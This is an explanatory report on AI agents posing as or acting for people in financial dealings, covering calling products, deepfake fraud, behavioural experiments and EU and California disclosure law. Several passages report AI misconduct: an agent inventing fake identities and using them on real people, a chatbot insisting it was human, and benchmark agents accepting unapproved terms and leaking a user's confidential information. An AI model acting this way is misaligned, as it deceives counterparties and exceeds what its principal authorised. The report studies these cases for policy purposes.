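# AI agents posing as human participants in financial interactions: disclosure rules and the detection of non-human counterparties

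## Cases in which software has taken the place of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps to carry out a task, such as holding a phone call, negotiating a bill or placing an order. Companies and individuals now use these agents in dealings where the other side could once assume it was dealing with a person. In finance, these include research calls, job interviews, payment requests, negotiations and trades. People who deploy an agent need to know when to disclose that it is an AI, and those who receive its calls or messages need to know how far a voice, a face or a well-written email is still evidence of a human.

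Expert networks sell investors paid conversations with people who know an industry from the inside. A fund thinking of buying shares in a maker of chip equipment, for example, might pay for an hour with someone whose job used to be buying that equipment. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026), published by the news site Semafor in October, reports that investors' interest in AI has drawn impostors to these networks, including chatbots and deepfakes, which are generated video or audio that passes for a real person. Gemma Postlethwaite, chief executive of the expert network GLG, said that "anybody who knows anything about AI" is in high demand. According to Hoffman, the networks are working on extra screening, identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

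Even if the answers sound right, the investor is worse off, because they are paying for knowledge that is not in public text. A language model answers from the text it learned from and whatever it can look up, so the best it can offer is roughly what the fund's own analysts could get from a similar model for almost nothing. At worst, it invents a plausible detail about order delays, and the fund cannot tell that detail from a real memory. Investors also often use these calls to check something they have already heard. If a rumor has appeared in the trade press and the "expert" repeats it because it was in its source text, the fund counts one piece of evidence twice and may take a larger position as a result.

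Two further harms don't depend on the quality of the answers. A fund's questions show what it is thinking of trading, and if the expert is an impostor, an unknown operator hears them. A fund that trades on leaked confidential information can also break insider-trading law, so it matters whether the expert still works for the company under discussion and what he or she has promised to keep secret. Asking about the expert's employer gives no protection if the expert doesn't exist.

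Expert networks benefit when this problem looks large, since impostors make vetting worth paying for. They are also best placed to see the applicants.

### Four situations that look alike

Chatbots and deepfakes can involve quite different deceptions, and sometimes none, though headlines often mention them together. Three terms help to separate them. The counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a call, negotiation, contract or trade. The principal is the person or company that a human or AI agent acts for, and that is responsible for what the agent does. Impersonation means pretending to be a particular real person. A chatbot that poses as a retired data-center engineer with a made-up name deceives its counterparty but impersonates no one.

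| What the counterparty meets | Who is speaking | What the counterparty may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that announces itself | Software, for a principal it usually names | Perhaps that the agent has more authority than it does |
| An AI agent that acts for a real principal without announcing itself | Software | That a human is speaking |
| An AI voice or face that impersonates a named person | Software, or a human using it | That this particular person is speaking |
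| A human who speaks through a generated face or voice | A human | That the face or voice is the speaker's own |

The rows overlap a little. For example, a criminal who talks live through a clone of a chief executive's voice belongs in both of the last two. The separation is still useful because a test that checks only for a human would let that criminal through and stop an honest automated booking assistant.

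### Agents that announce themselves

GLG must keep software from taking the expert's place in its calls, but it also sells software that interviews experts. On August 6, 2026, two months before the Semafor article, GLG (2026) announced an enhanced version of what it calls AI-Moderated Calls, in which an AI system on the buyer's side talks with a human expert. A client who orders such a call knows that software will take part, but the expert has to be told separately, and the product's name does not guarantee that this happens.

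Google's Gemini assistant can telephone businesses on a user's behalf. On November 17, 2026, Google vice president Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks in Gemini, the mode in which the assistant carries out errands, was now free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) recounts an example from Woodward, who asked Gemini to arrange an early Friday service for the family car. It called the two nearest dealerships at the same time, waited on hold and booked a slot in under five minutes. It disclosed at once that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls. Rosenberg (2026), in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*, lists Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska as states where Google does not offer the calling feature.

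Google described the opening of the call more exactly for an earlier release, which was limited to owners of one Pixel phone model in the United States. Blake (2026) summarizes the company's support pages in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*. Gemini identifies itself as an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf, gives the user's name and discloses that it is recording. If the user takes over during the call, Gemini announces that as well. Google barred this version from completing financial transactions and from telemarketing. The call goes out over the user's own mobile number, so the business sees an ordinary customer's number and learns only from the spoken opening that the caller is an AI.

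Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, became able to make phone calls in late October 2026. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes the terms of service dated October 31. Each call must be identified as coming from a virtual assistant acting on someone's behalf, and users cannot switch the disclosure off. The terms also make the customer the "caller of record", responsible for the commitments the agent enters into, including ones the customer did not intend. In the vocabulary above, the customer is the principal, though Hembree notes that a company's terms do not settle every question of liability. A listener could still think the caller is human, because "virtual assistant" is also a common job title for people who do office work remotely.

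The third product, CALL-E, leaves disclosure more to the user. It comes from the Singapore company AI Rudder and places calls on behalf of other agents, such as ChatGPT or Meta's Muse. According to the company's release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), the standard opening gives the product's name and describes the caller as a voice agent. Users can reword it. A check before dialing stops a call from posing as the FBI or the emergency services, but the release describes no rule that keeps the words "voice agent" in the opening. The release also advertises how well the product handles pauses and interruptions. The company's chief executive explains that when an agent gets these wrong, the person on the line realizes that it is an AI and hangs up. Better timing helps the user, but it also removes one cue that could have helped a listener recognize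 an AI whose user had edited the introduction.

All of these descriptions come from the companies that make the products, even those reported by journalists. Accounts from people who answer the calls are rarer. *"회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유* (김, 2026), a Korean news story whose headline begins "Something that isn't a person phoned our company", relays one from December 2026. A recruiter, writing anonymously on a forum for office workers, had invited applicants to interviews by text message. That afternoon a caller introduced itself as an applicant's AI assistant and asked whether the interview could be moved. The recruiter found the voice fairly humanlike and the experience bewildering, and thought less of the applicant for it. Another forum user said they had asked such a caller, for privacy reasons, to have the applicant phone personally, but it kept repeating the same question.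 Both posts are unverified, but they suggest that listeners can learn from an announcement that the caller is an AI and still be unsure whether it really speaks for the person it names.

### Agents that act for someone without announcing themselves

The clearest history is that of Google Duplex, the 2018 predecessor of Gemini's calling feature. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* recalls that Duplex booked appointments in a voice that mimicked a human's, down to "umm" and "ah". The demonstration led people to ask whether a calling bot should identify itself. Android Authority described a later demonstration in which Duplex introduced itself and asked permission to record. In November 2018, The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* reported on a VentureBeat test that recorded a real Duplex call to a restaurant. The vague disclosure in that call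 renewed concerns about transparency.

According to TechSpot, by July 2025 Google's next calling feature opened every call with an announcement that it was an automated system from Google calling on behalf of a user. In November 2026, Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* reported that the Duplex technology was part of Tasks in Gemini. The same line of technology has therefore been used with both clear and unclear disclosure, because the technology does not require an announcement and people decide what it should say.

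Recent cases are harder to verify. MediaPost's *Counterfeit People Are Already In Your Inbox* (July 2026) is a complaint about pleasant morning emails from "Joe, Sally, or Fred", each checking in or following up. The columnist's suspicion does not show that an AI agent wrote any given email, since a salesperson with a template could produce much the same thing. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent has named parties, but Amazon's claim that the agent hid what it was is still only an allegation.

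An agent of this kind may do no visible harm. Hembree relays a user's account of Grok Bot negotiating with the internet provider Comcast for about 25 minutes. It turned down three attempts to sell extra services, cited a competitor's offer and asked the user's approval before accepting. The user reported saving nearly $500 a year, a figure that nobody has checked against Comcast's records. If the call had not opened with a disclosure, Comcast would still have had a real customer who meant to pay, and the price might have been the same. But its representative would have read a pause or a threat to leave as a person's, and would have bargained accordingly. Whether that is a wrong, and where the law treats it as one, is much less clear than in a case of theft.

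An agent can also pose as a human without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which an AI agent created fake online identities and used them on real people, without any instruction to deceive. The Institute found no resulting real-world harm and cautioned that the test conditions differed from public use of the models.

### Voices and messages that impersonate a named person

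In early August 2026, attackers telephoned employees of some of Wall Street's largest money managers, seeking sensitive data. *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that named Point72, Citadel, Millennium and Two Sigma as targets, along with several private equity firms it did not name. Vishing, or voice phishing, means tricking people by phone into giving up passwords or access. Two Sigma said it had blocked the attempt and had no indication that its data or systems were affected. Point72 told its investors that an initial review had found no theft of client information. Spokespeople for Point72, Citadel and Millennium declined to comment to Bloomberg.

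There is therefore good evidence that the attacks took place, since one target confirmed it on the record and another informed its own investors. There is less evidence that AI was involved. Cohen writes that the hackers used AI voice cloning but does not identify anyone whose voice they copied, and Two Sigma's statement mentions a vishing campaign but not AI. A day later Randall (2026), in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier*, pointed out that the phone has long been used for such attacks by hackers, including the group Scattered Spider, which has had many corporate victims. A confident caller can claim to be from the IT desk without using a cloned voice. AI probably helped in some way, with the scripts or the volume of calls if not the voices. Vinod Paul, whose firm sells security services to hedge funds, told Bloomberg that attackers who could once go after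 50 firms in a targeted attack can now go after 1,000. This is a vendor's impression of scale, unsupported by a count. The published facts do not prove that a machine impersonated a particular colleague in the hedge-fund attacks.

A smaller, text-only case is better documented on that point. Poldrack (2026), in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, describes an email of October 6, 2026 that praised Poldrack's book. It was sent under the name of David Epstein, a best-selling nonfiction writer, from a Gmail address containing Epstein's name. The greeting was slightly odd, but Poldrack answered in earnest in case the message was genuine, and became fairly sure that no human was writing the replies only as the exchange went on. Poldrack reproduces the messages, including the false name and address. The conclusion that a language model wrote them is Poldrack's judgment, though a reasonable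 one.

Executives are more lucrative targets than authors. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* draws on the indictment to discuss one example, an alleged $129 million fraud.

### People behind generated faces

Sometimes the counterparty is human and only the face is synthetic. Fortune's *A recruiter agreed to interview what seemed like a desperate job candidate* (April 2025) describes a recruiter who realized that the candidate she had agreed to interview was a deepfake. The article is about deepfake filters, which replace the face of whoever is at the camera, so a real person listens and answers under a false identity. The case rests on the first-hand account of the recruiter, who is named.

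The practice is older than capable chatbots. GZERO Media notes that the FBI reported a rise in 2022 in complaints about the use of deepfakes and stolen personal information to apply for remote jobs. Language models could hardly have held a job interview on their own at that time, so a person was almost certainly doing the talking. Biometric Update cites a US Justice Department statement that more than 300 American firms had unknowingly hired impostors with ties to North Korea for IT work. Writers on deepfakes often quote this figure, so it is easy to overlook that it covers people using false identities and doesn't show how many of them used a generated face.

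For an employer or an expert network, a disguised person may be a worse problem than an AI agent. Such an applicant can answer an unexpected question, laugh at a joke and describe the weather outside, and may do the job competently for months with access to the company's systems.

Companies can also use generated faces in ordinary business. Fortune reported in May 2025 that the Swiss bank UBS was seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars of its own analysts. The bank itself is using its analysts' likenesses, and a client who knows that the video is synthetic is not misled about who is behind it. A detector that looks only for synthetic video would flag both the UBS analyst's avatar and the false job applicant.

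### Why nobody can count the cases

The cases above came to light because a maker advertised its product, a target noticed something wrong, or an authority investigated. Each of these sources misses many cases. Makers advertise the agents that disclose they are software. Targets report the attempts they caught, which will tend to be the clumsy ones. Investigators mostly get involved after money or data has gone missing.

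Published lists have the same gaps. The Irish Examiner's *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale* covers an analysis from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. The analysis lists over twelve recent cases that it classes as "impersonation for profit". In one of them, a fake video showed the premier of Western Australia recommending an investment scheme. These examples can show that such fraud exists and that the tools are cheap, but not what share of calls or applications is fraudulent. Biometric Update also quotes an estimate from the research firm Gartner that one job candidate in four will be fake by 2028. That estimate does not give the share either, because it is a forecast and "fake" covers more than software.

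The North Korean hires offer the closest available evidence of what screening misses. The Justice Department disclosed that more than 300 firms had reviewed and hired these applicants. No comparable figure exists for undisclosed AI agents, meaning those that take part in an exchange without the other side learning that they are AI, when they work for honest principals. No theft prompts anyone to investigate, and a counterparty who never suspected anything has nothing to report. The base rate, or the share of all counterparties that are machines, is unknown for expert calls, negotiations and most other dealings in which people assume they are talking to a person. An expert network that caught five impostors last year would not know how many others it had missed.

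## Deciding what needs to be known about a counterparty

Someone who asks whether a counterparty is "real" may be asking any of four questions:

- Is a human taking part?
- Which person or firm is on the other side?
- Who answers for what the counterparty says if it turns out to be false?
- Did the principal authorize the agent to do this particular thing?

A check can establish one fact about a counterparty and leave others unknown. A bank clerk on the phone can be human, correctly named and employed by a solvent bank, but have no authority to lower the interest rate. Grok Bot is not human, but its terms make the customer responsible for what it agrees to.

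A party can choose among the questions by imagining the unwelcome answer to each and considering what it would then do differently. If it would do nothing differently, the check takes time and reduces privacy for no benefit.

### Four settings

On a paid expert call, the fund is buying a person's memory of a job, so it needs a human. A human voice is weak evidence of that memory, because the applicant could be reading out a chatbot's answers. The fund therefore also has to establish who the expert is and whether they held the job. The question of authority is unusual here, because the expert speaks for nobody else but may still owe a former employer secrecy. Knowing who will pay for a false answer helps less than usual, because a refunded fee is tiny compared with the loss on a bad trade.

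Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow $2 million and an AI agent negotiates for it by email. The manufacturer must repay the loan, so the lender needs to know which company is borrowing and whether it will stand by the terms. Whether a person typed the emails doesn't affect the company's ability to repay. Similarly, the buyer in a negotiated sale needs a seller who owns the goods and is obligated to deliver them.

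In such a deal, an agent may accept a term that its principal never approved. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents bargain for a user against a scripted counterparty, recorded such agreements. A guard in the program code that checked binding steps prevented nearly all of them. It did not stop agents from giving away the user's confidential information, because it did not inspect their messages. One revealing sentence lowered the benchmark's scaled measure of the gains from a deal by about 0.3. A lender cannot see whether the other side's agent has such a guard, so it would do better to have the company itself confirm the final terms.

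An exchange's order book lists the current offers to buy and sell a share. The exchange matches these offers without telling either side who the other is, and a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and makes sure that shares and cash change hands. Someone who buys 500 shares gets the same shares at the same price whether the seller is a pension fund's clerk or a program, and would do nothing differently if they knew which. The exchange and the regulator do need to trace an order to a responsible firm, and some exchanges and regulators require an algorithm flag, a code that marks an order as coming from a program.

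When executives present results and take questions on a call with analysts, listeners need to know that the company stands behind the figures and that the voice belongs to its finance chief, since a convincing impostor could move the share price. If the company disclosed that an avatar was reading the prepared remarks, investors would probably lose little, because the company approves that text in advance. They could lose more if the avatar also took questions, because an executive who has to answer at once may hesitate or choose words that suggest an order is in doubt. The company has less reason to care whether a human is asking, because everyone on the call hears the answer.

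### What investors do with live calls

There is some evidence that professional investors value that question period. *AI Automation and Effort Allocation* examines what hedge funds did after they began using software to collect company filings from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The study used the SEC's server logs to identify when a fund first downloaded filings at machine speed, meaning at least five within a minute and a very large number that day. It found 22 funds that switched and compared them with funds that never did, using transcripts of earnings calls from 2006 to 2017.

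After automating, funds took part in up to 59% more calls per quarter than the comparison funds, an increase of about 0.4 from an average of 0.7. The funds that automated also asked more questions on the calls they joined. Among them, those that joined more calls afterwards earned higher returns. The study's explanation is that software freed analysts from gathering documents, and they spent the time on something software could not do for them.

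The evidence has several weak points. Twenty-two is a small number of funds, and in the quarter-by-quarter results the rise appeared only in the first quarter after the change. Hedge funds as a whole went from taking part in 27% of these calls at the start of the period to 6% at the end. The study also cites earlier work on institutional investors in general that found no overall increase in attendance after automation.

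Most importantly, the data predate capable language models and do not separate the effect of an answer being human from the effect of its being live. A fund on a call can put its own question to someone who knows the company from inside and get an answer that was not in the filings. That supports paying for access to people with private knowledge, on expert calls as well as analyst calls. To test whether people respond to a counterparty being human, researchers have to change only whether participants believe it is human.

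### Cooperation

The standard tool for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds against either another person or a bot. The bot ran a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long defection. The experimenters told about half the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

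People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, so the bots were slightly better partners. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to erase the bots' advantage. This prejudice did not fade as people experienced the bot's good behavior. Telling another 190 participants that people do better when they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

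Later work often found the same reluctance. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes this "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding and adds that people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine. The kind of machine people think they face also seems to matter. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants at first cooperated less with a supposed rule-based program than with a supposed language model, and some who thought they faced a language model tried to make a good impression on it.

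Unlike the 2019 bot, which only chose moves, today's agents can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a similar game played in a laboratory by 234 people, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Without conversation, participants cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. When participants chatted before every round, those playing with another human cooperated about eight points less than those playing with the model, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last games.

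So the machine penalty did not appear when the two sides could talk. The experiment can't show that talking removed it, because no human pairs played without chat, so we don't know how large the penalty would have been. The model was also an easy partner, opening with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten. People still played differently against it: their most common strategy was to cooperate regardless of what it did, whereas with a human it was to copy the other player's last move. Cooperating regardless works well with a cooperative model, but it leaves people open to exploitation by an agent whose owner has told it to win.

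### Bargaining

In a negotiation over price, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, and the results are less favorable to machines. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, recruited 2,234 people to split 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI, so any difference in treatment had to come from the label.

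In groups that mixed the two labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less than those labeled as human (£0.73 a round against £0.88). They joined slightly fewer final agreements (84% against 88%), but most of the gap came from worse terms. When human-labeled players faced one opponent with each label, their opening proposals gave the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The gap persisted even in deals that all three players accepted, and showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

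The researchers told some groups that the AI was independent and others that it was acting for a human. The gap was £0.16 a round in the first case and £0.15 in the second. For someone thinking of sending an agent to negotiate, the data give little sign that naming a human principal helps, though they cannot rule out a modest benefit.

Other experiments suggest that people behave differently when an AI's earnings go to a human, though not always to that human's benefit. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, studied a game in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People generally treated algorithms and humans alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people bargain over 100 points with a GPT-based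 agent in up to three stages of offer and counteroffer, where delay reduced what both sides received. Proposers offered more to humans than to the agent, and learning that another participant might receive the agent's earnings did not significantly raise their offers. It did make people more willing to accept an unfair offer from the agent, and the two sides reached agreement sooner.

The evidence on whether people treat AI negotiators like human ones seems mixed, as Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) say in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. The games used in the studies differ in who moves first, whether the parties can talk and whether a deal needs everyone's consent. None of them resembles a loan negotiation between two firms with lawyers. But they do show that labeling a negotiator as an AI can change the price, so the other party has a practical reason to want to know, even though the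 agent's owner has a financial reason not to disclose it.

### Persuasion

An agent that negotiates or sells also tries to change the other side's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The listeners did not know whether a human or an AI was writing to them. Most conversations concerned British political questions, and the study measured how far listeners' agreement shifted on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had a neutral chat.

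Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved listeners' views by 8.3 points. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still less persuasive. In a separate test with real money, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

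The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

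Checking that a counterparty is human would therefore give incomplete protection against this kind of persuasion. A salesperson who pastes in a model's replies could probably achieve much of the same effect, though the experiments did not test this because pasting was disabled. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. A stream of claims that arrives faster than anyone can check it should put an investor on guard, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

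The AI's effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for opinions but less so for finance, where someone who signs a contract on the day of the conversation is still bound by it after the effect fades.

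*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on trust, a simulated romance scam in which 22 people exchanged messages with a human and with a language model instructed never to reveal what it was. They trusted the model more and complied with its requests more often. Once the researchers disclosed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 could say which, but by then it was too late to help them. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

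### Trading

In an anonymous market nobody can punish or favor a particular machine, but traders may still behave differently if they think machines are present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, tested this by changing only what people expected. In their design, described in a 2015 working paper of the same title, groups of six traded an asset that paid a random dividend in each of 15 rounds. Participants knew the average dividend, so they could calculate that the asset was worth 360 units at the start and 24 less after each round. In experiments of this type, prices usually climb far above that value and then crash.

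The comparison involved 144 participants, all men and mostly students. Half knew that only humans were trading, while the other half were told that an algorithm might be present, although none was. Prices stayed closer to the asset's true worth in the second group. The researchers could not say why. People may get less excited when they expect a machine, or they may expect it to trade more sensibly and so see less chance of selling to someone who will overpay.

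Later experiments did not confirm this as a general rule. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found that announcing that robots might be present did not change the accuracy of prices. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* describes an experiment in which participants could start and stop their own trading robots. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading, but the markets with robots also had sudden crashes and price surges early on, which the manual markets did not.

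Even if the 2018 result holds in some markets, it supports reminding traders that algorithms exist, not telling a buyer whether a particular seller was a program. People may react to individual labels only when they can tell individuals apart. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found a similar pattern outside finance. When people saw only anonymous group totals, the group's behavior predicted whether they cooperated, but their partners' labels did not.

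### Whether people are entitled to know

Calls for machines to identify themselves predate today's language models. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed that designers make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else and have them identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The title refers to a British law of 1865 that required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023). He likened software that passes for a person to counterfeit money and wanted severe penalties for people who make or distribute such software.

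Undisclosed AI agents might concern everyone for the same reason forged banknotes do. A forged note harms people who never touch it, because shopkeepers begin to doubt genuine notes as well. Similarly, each undisclosed agent makes human callers a little harder to believe, and its owner bears almost none of that harm.

Hiding an agent also wrongs the person it talks to. Someone who thinks a human is listening may confide a money worry, or soften a demand to spare a stranger's feelings. An undisclosed agent gains these concessions through a false impression. The bargaining results strengthen this complaint, because if people offer less when they know they are dealing with a machine, an owner who hides it gets money the other side would have kept. Being able to sue the principal does not fix this, since the agent may never have made a false statement and the other side may never find out. The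 ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever material or psychological harm could result. Even the narrower right would cover a loan negotiation.

Some think a liable principal is enough, because a lender can sue a named, solvent company that must honor its agent's promises, and a human voice doesn't provide that recourse. A rule that depends on whether the counterparty is human also has to define how much the human must do. A call-center worker who reads out a model's replies would need no label, although the customer hears the model's words either way. In the 2019 experiment, labels also reduced cooperation, which could have earned both players more. Labels may also penalize people with good reasons to delegate, such as someone who stammers or has to negotiate in a second language. In Godazgar and colleagues'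 game, speaking for a human did not clearly protect an agent from the penalty.

People might agree to give up knowing whether a counterparty is a machine in return for smoother dealings, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues noted that a machine cannot ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away. They suggested that society might instead settle on a general policy, much as orchestras agreed to hear musicians from behind a screen. The analogy is imperfect because the screen hides a musician's sex, which has nothing to do with how well they play, while a negotiator who asks about a machine often wants to know something relevant, such as how many other lenders it is talking to at the same moment.

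The argument from joint gains looks weaker than it did in 2019. Cooperation did not suffer in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment once the two sides could talk, and an agent that negotiates by phone or email can always talk. In the three-player game, the label mostly moved points from one player to another. That may be unfair to the person represented, but it destroys little value. A field experiment on selling loans also suggests that how much harm disclosure does depends on its timing. The argument from liability has held up better, but it depends on there being a principal who can be found and can pay, and those who most want to hide are the least likely to have one. On balance, people have a good claim to know whether the other side is human when they bargain, confide or weigh advice. Disclosure would protect almost nothing in an order book, where no one forms any impression of the other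 side.

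## Laws that require an AI system to say what it is

Legislators have accepted only part of that claim. European Union law protects anyone who deals directly with an AI system, including people at work. Most of the US state laws protect consumers, meaning people who buy things for themselves or their households, and some bind only certain kinds of company. Whether an AI agent has to identify itself therefore depends on who and where both sides are. Anyone about to deploy one can work through these questions in order:

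1. Where is the person on the other side?
2. Is that person a consumer, or acting for a business?
3. What triggers the disclosure duty, the legal obligation to reveal that AI is taking part?
4. What must the agent disclose, and when?
5. Whom does the law bind, who enforces it, and how large is the penalty?

Whether an agent must disclose that it is an AI depends first on the location of the person it contacts, because these laws mostly protect people within a territory, wherever the caller is. An agent that phones people across the United States may have to disclose this in Maine but not in Texas.

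### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (European Commission, *Article 50*).

The duty to disclose an interactive AI system falls on its provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally. A bank that builds its own voice agent is a provider, but one that buys an agent and runs it as supplied is normally only a deployer, so the seller has to build in the disclosure.

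The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, explain how to apply the article. They do not bind courts, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow them. Under the guidelines, the duty covers two-way exchanges in which the AI system itself communicates with a human. It does not cover a call-center worker who reads out a model's replies, or an email that an agent drafted and a person properly reviewed and sent. A company is not exempt merely because a person could have stepped in. Two agents that bargain with each other do not have to disclose that they are AI if no human takes part. Since a provider often can't know who will answer, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever a human is reasonably likely to be present.

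The guidelines cover people who act for a company as well as consumers, and the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists professionals among those protected.

The Commission wants people dealing with agents that book, negotiate or buy to know that the agent is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50 itself mentions only the agent's artificial nature. The Commission says the principal should be named so that authority and accountability are clear. This is sensible, but a company that named no principal could argue that the guidelines add a duty the legislature did not enact.

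On the phone, the agent should say explicitly at the start that it is an AI, for example "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone, a notice in the terms and conditions, or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. An agent that used only the "virtual assistant" wording of Grok Bot's terms with someone in the EU would probably not meet this standard. The provider also has to make sure that people learn they are dealing with an AI, whoever uses the product, so CALL-E's maker would take a legal risk by letting users reword the opening in the EU.

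The agent must disclose that it is an AI no later than its first interaction with each person. If a receptionist transfers the call to the treasurer, the agent must identify itself again. One notice per person is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice and insurance. The agent must also say what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused.

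A provider that relies on the exception for obvious cases has to identify the likely audience, consider what an average member of it would notice, and show that this person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. The exception is more likely to apply if the audience is professional and less likely if the system has a human-sounding voice. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognize one. Few agents that make natural-sounding phone calls could rely on this exception. Another exception lets authorities use undercover AI agents against crime where the law authorizes it.

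Article 50(4) also requires anyone who professionally deploys a deepfake, such as a synthetic voice or face that resembles a real person, to disclose that the content is artificial. A company that gave its calling agent the voice of its finance chief would probably have to disclose that software had generated the voice, even if the provider had built in a notice.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles some systems, such as those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The EU delayed one part of Article 50, giving makers of generative systems already on the market in August until December 2, 2026 to add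 machine-readable marks to their output. The delay did not cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

### Three triggers in US state law

California's bot law (SB 1001) took effect in July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

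If a seller's chatbot poses as "Emma" from the sales team but describes the product accurately, a prosecutor may have no case because only the identity is false. The law firm Perkins Coie also points out that the statute applies only to communications on public-facing websites and applications. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary phone call.

California's SB 1001 protects a broader range of parties than most such laws. Its definition of "person", reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 17940*, includes corporations and partnerships, so a business that a bot deceives has the same protection as a consumer. SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own and is enforced through California's unfair competition law. When it considered the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) noted that the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice and allows courts to forbid it.

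In 2025 state assembly member Lori Wilson tried to remove the need to prove intent. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human. It would have required such bots to disclose what they were in their first message and answer truthfully when asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), cited a test by the magazine Wired in which a Meta chatbot modeled on a chef insisted that it was real, although an on-screen label identified it as AI. The committee recorded Microsoft's support, no known opposition and a 77-2 vote in the Assembly, but the bill stalled in committee that August.

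A narrower bill passed a year later. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text, which became law on September 28, 2026. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The disclosure must be in the same medium as the conversation. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under the law. As a California statute, it would normally take effect on January 1, 2027.

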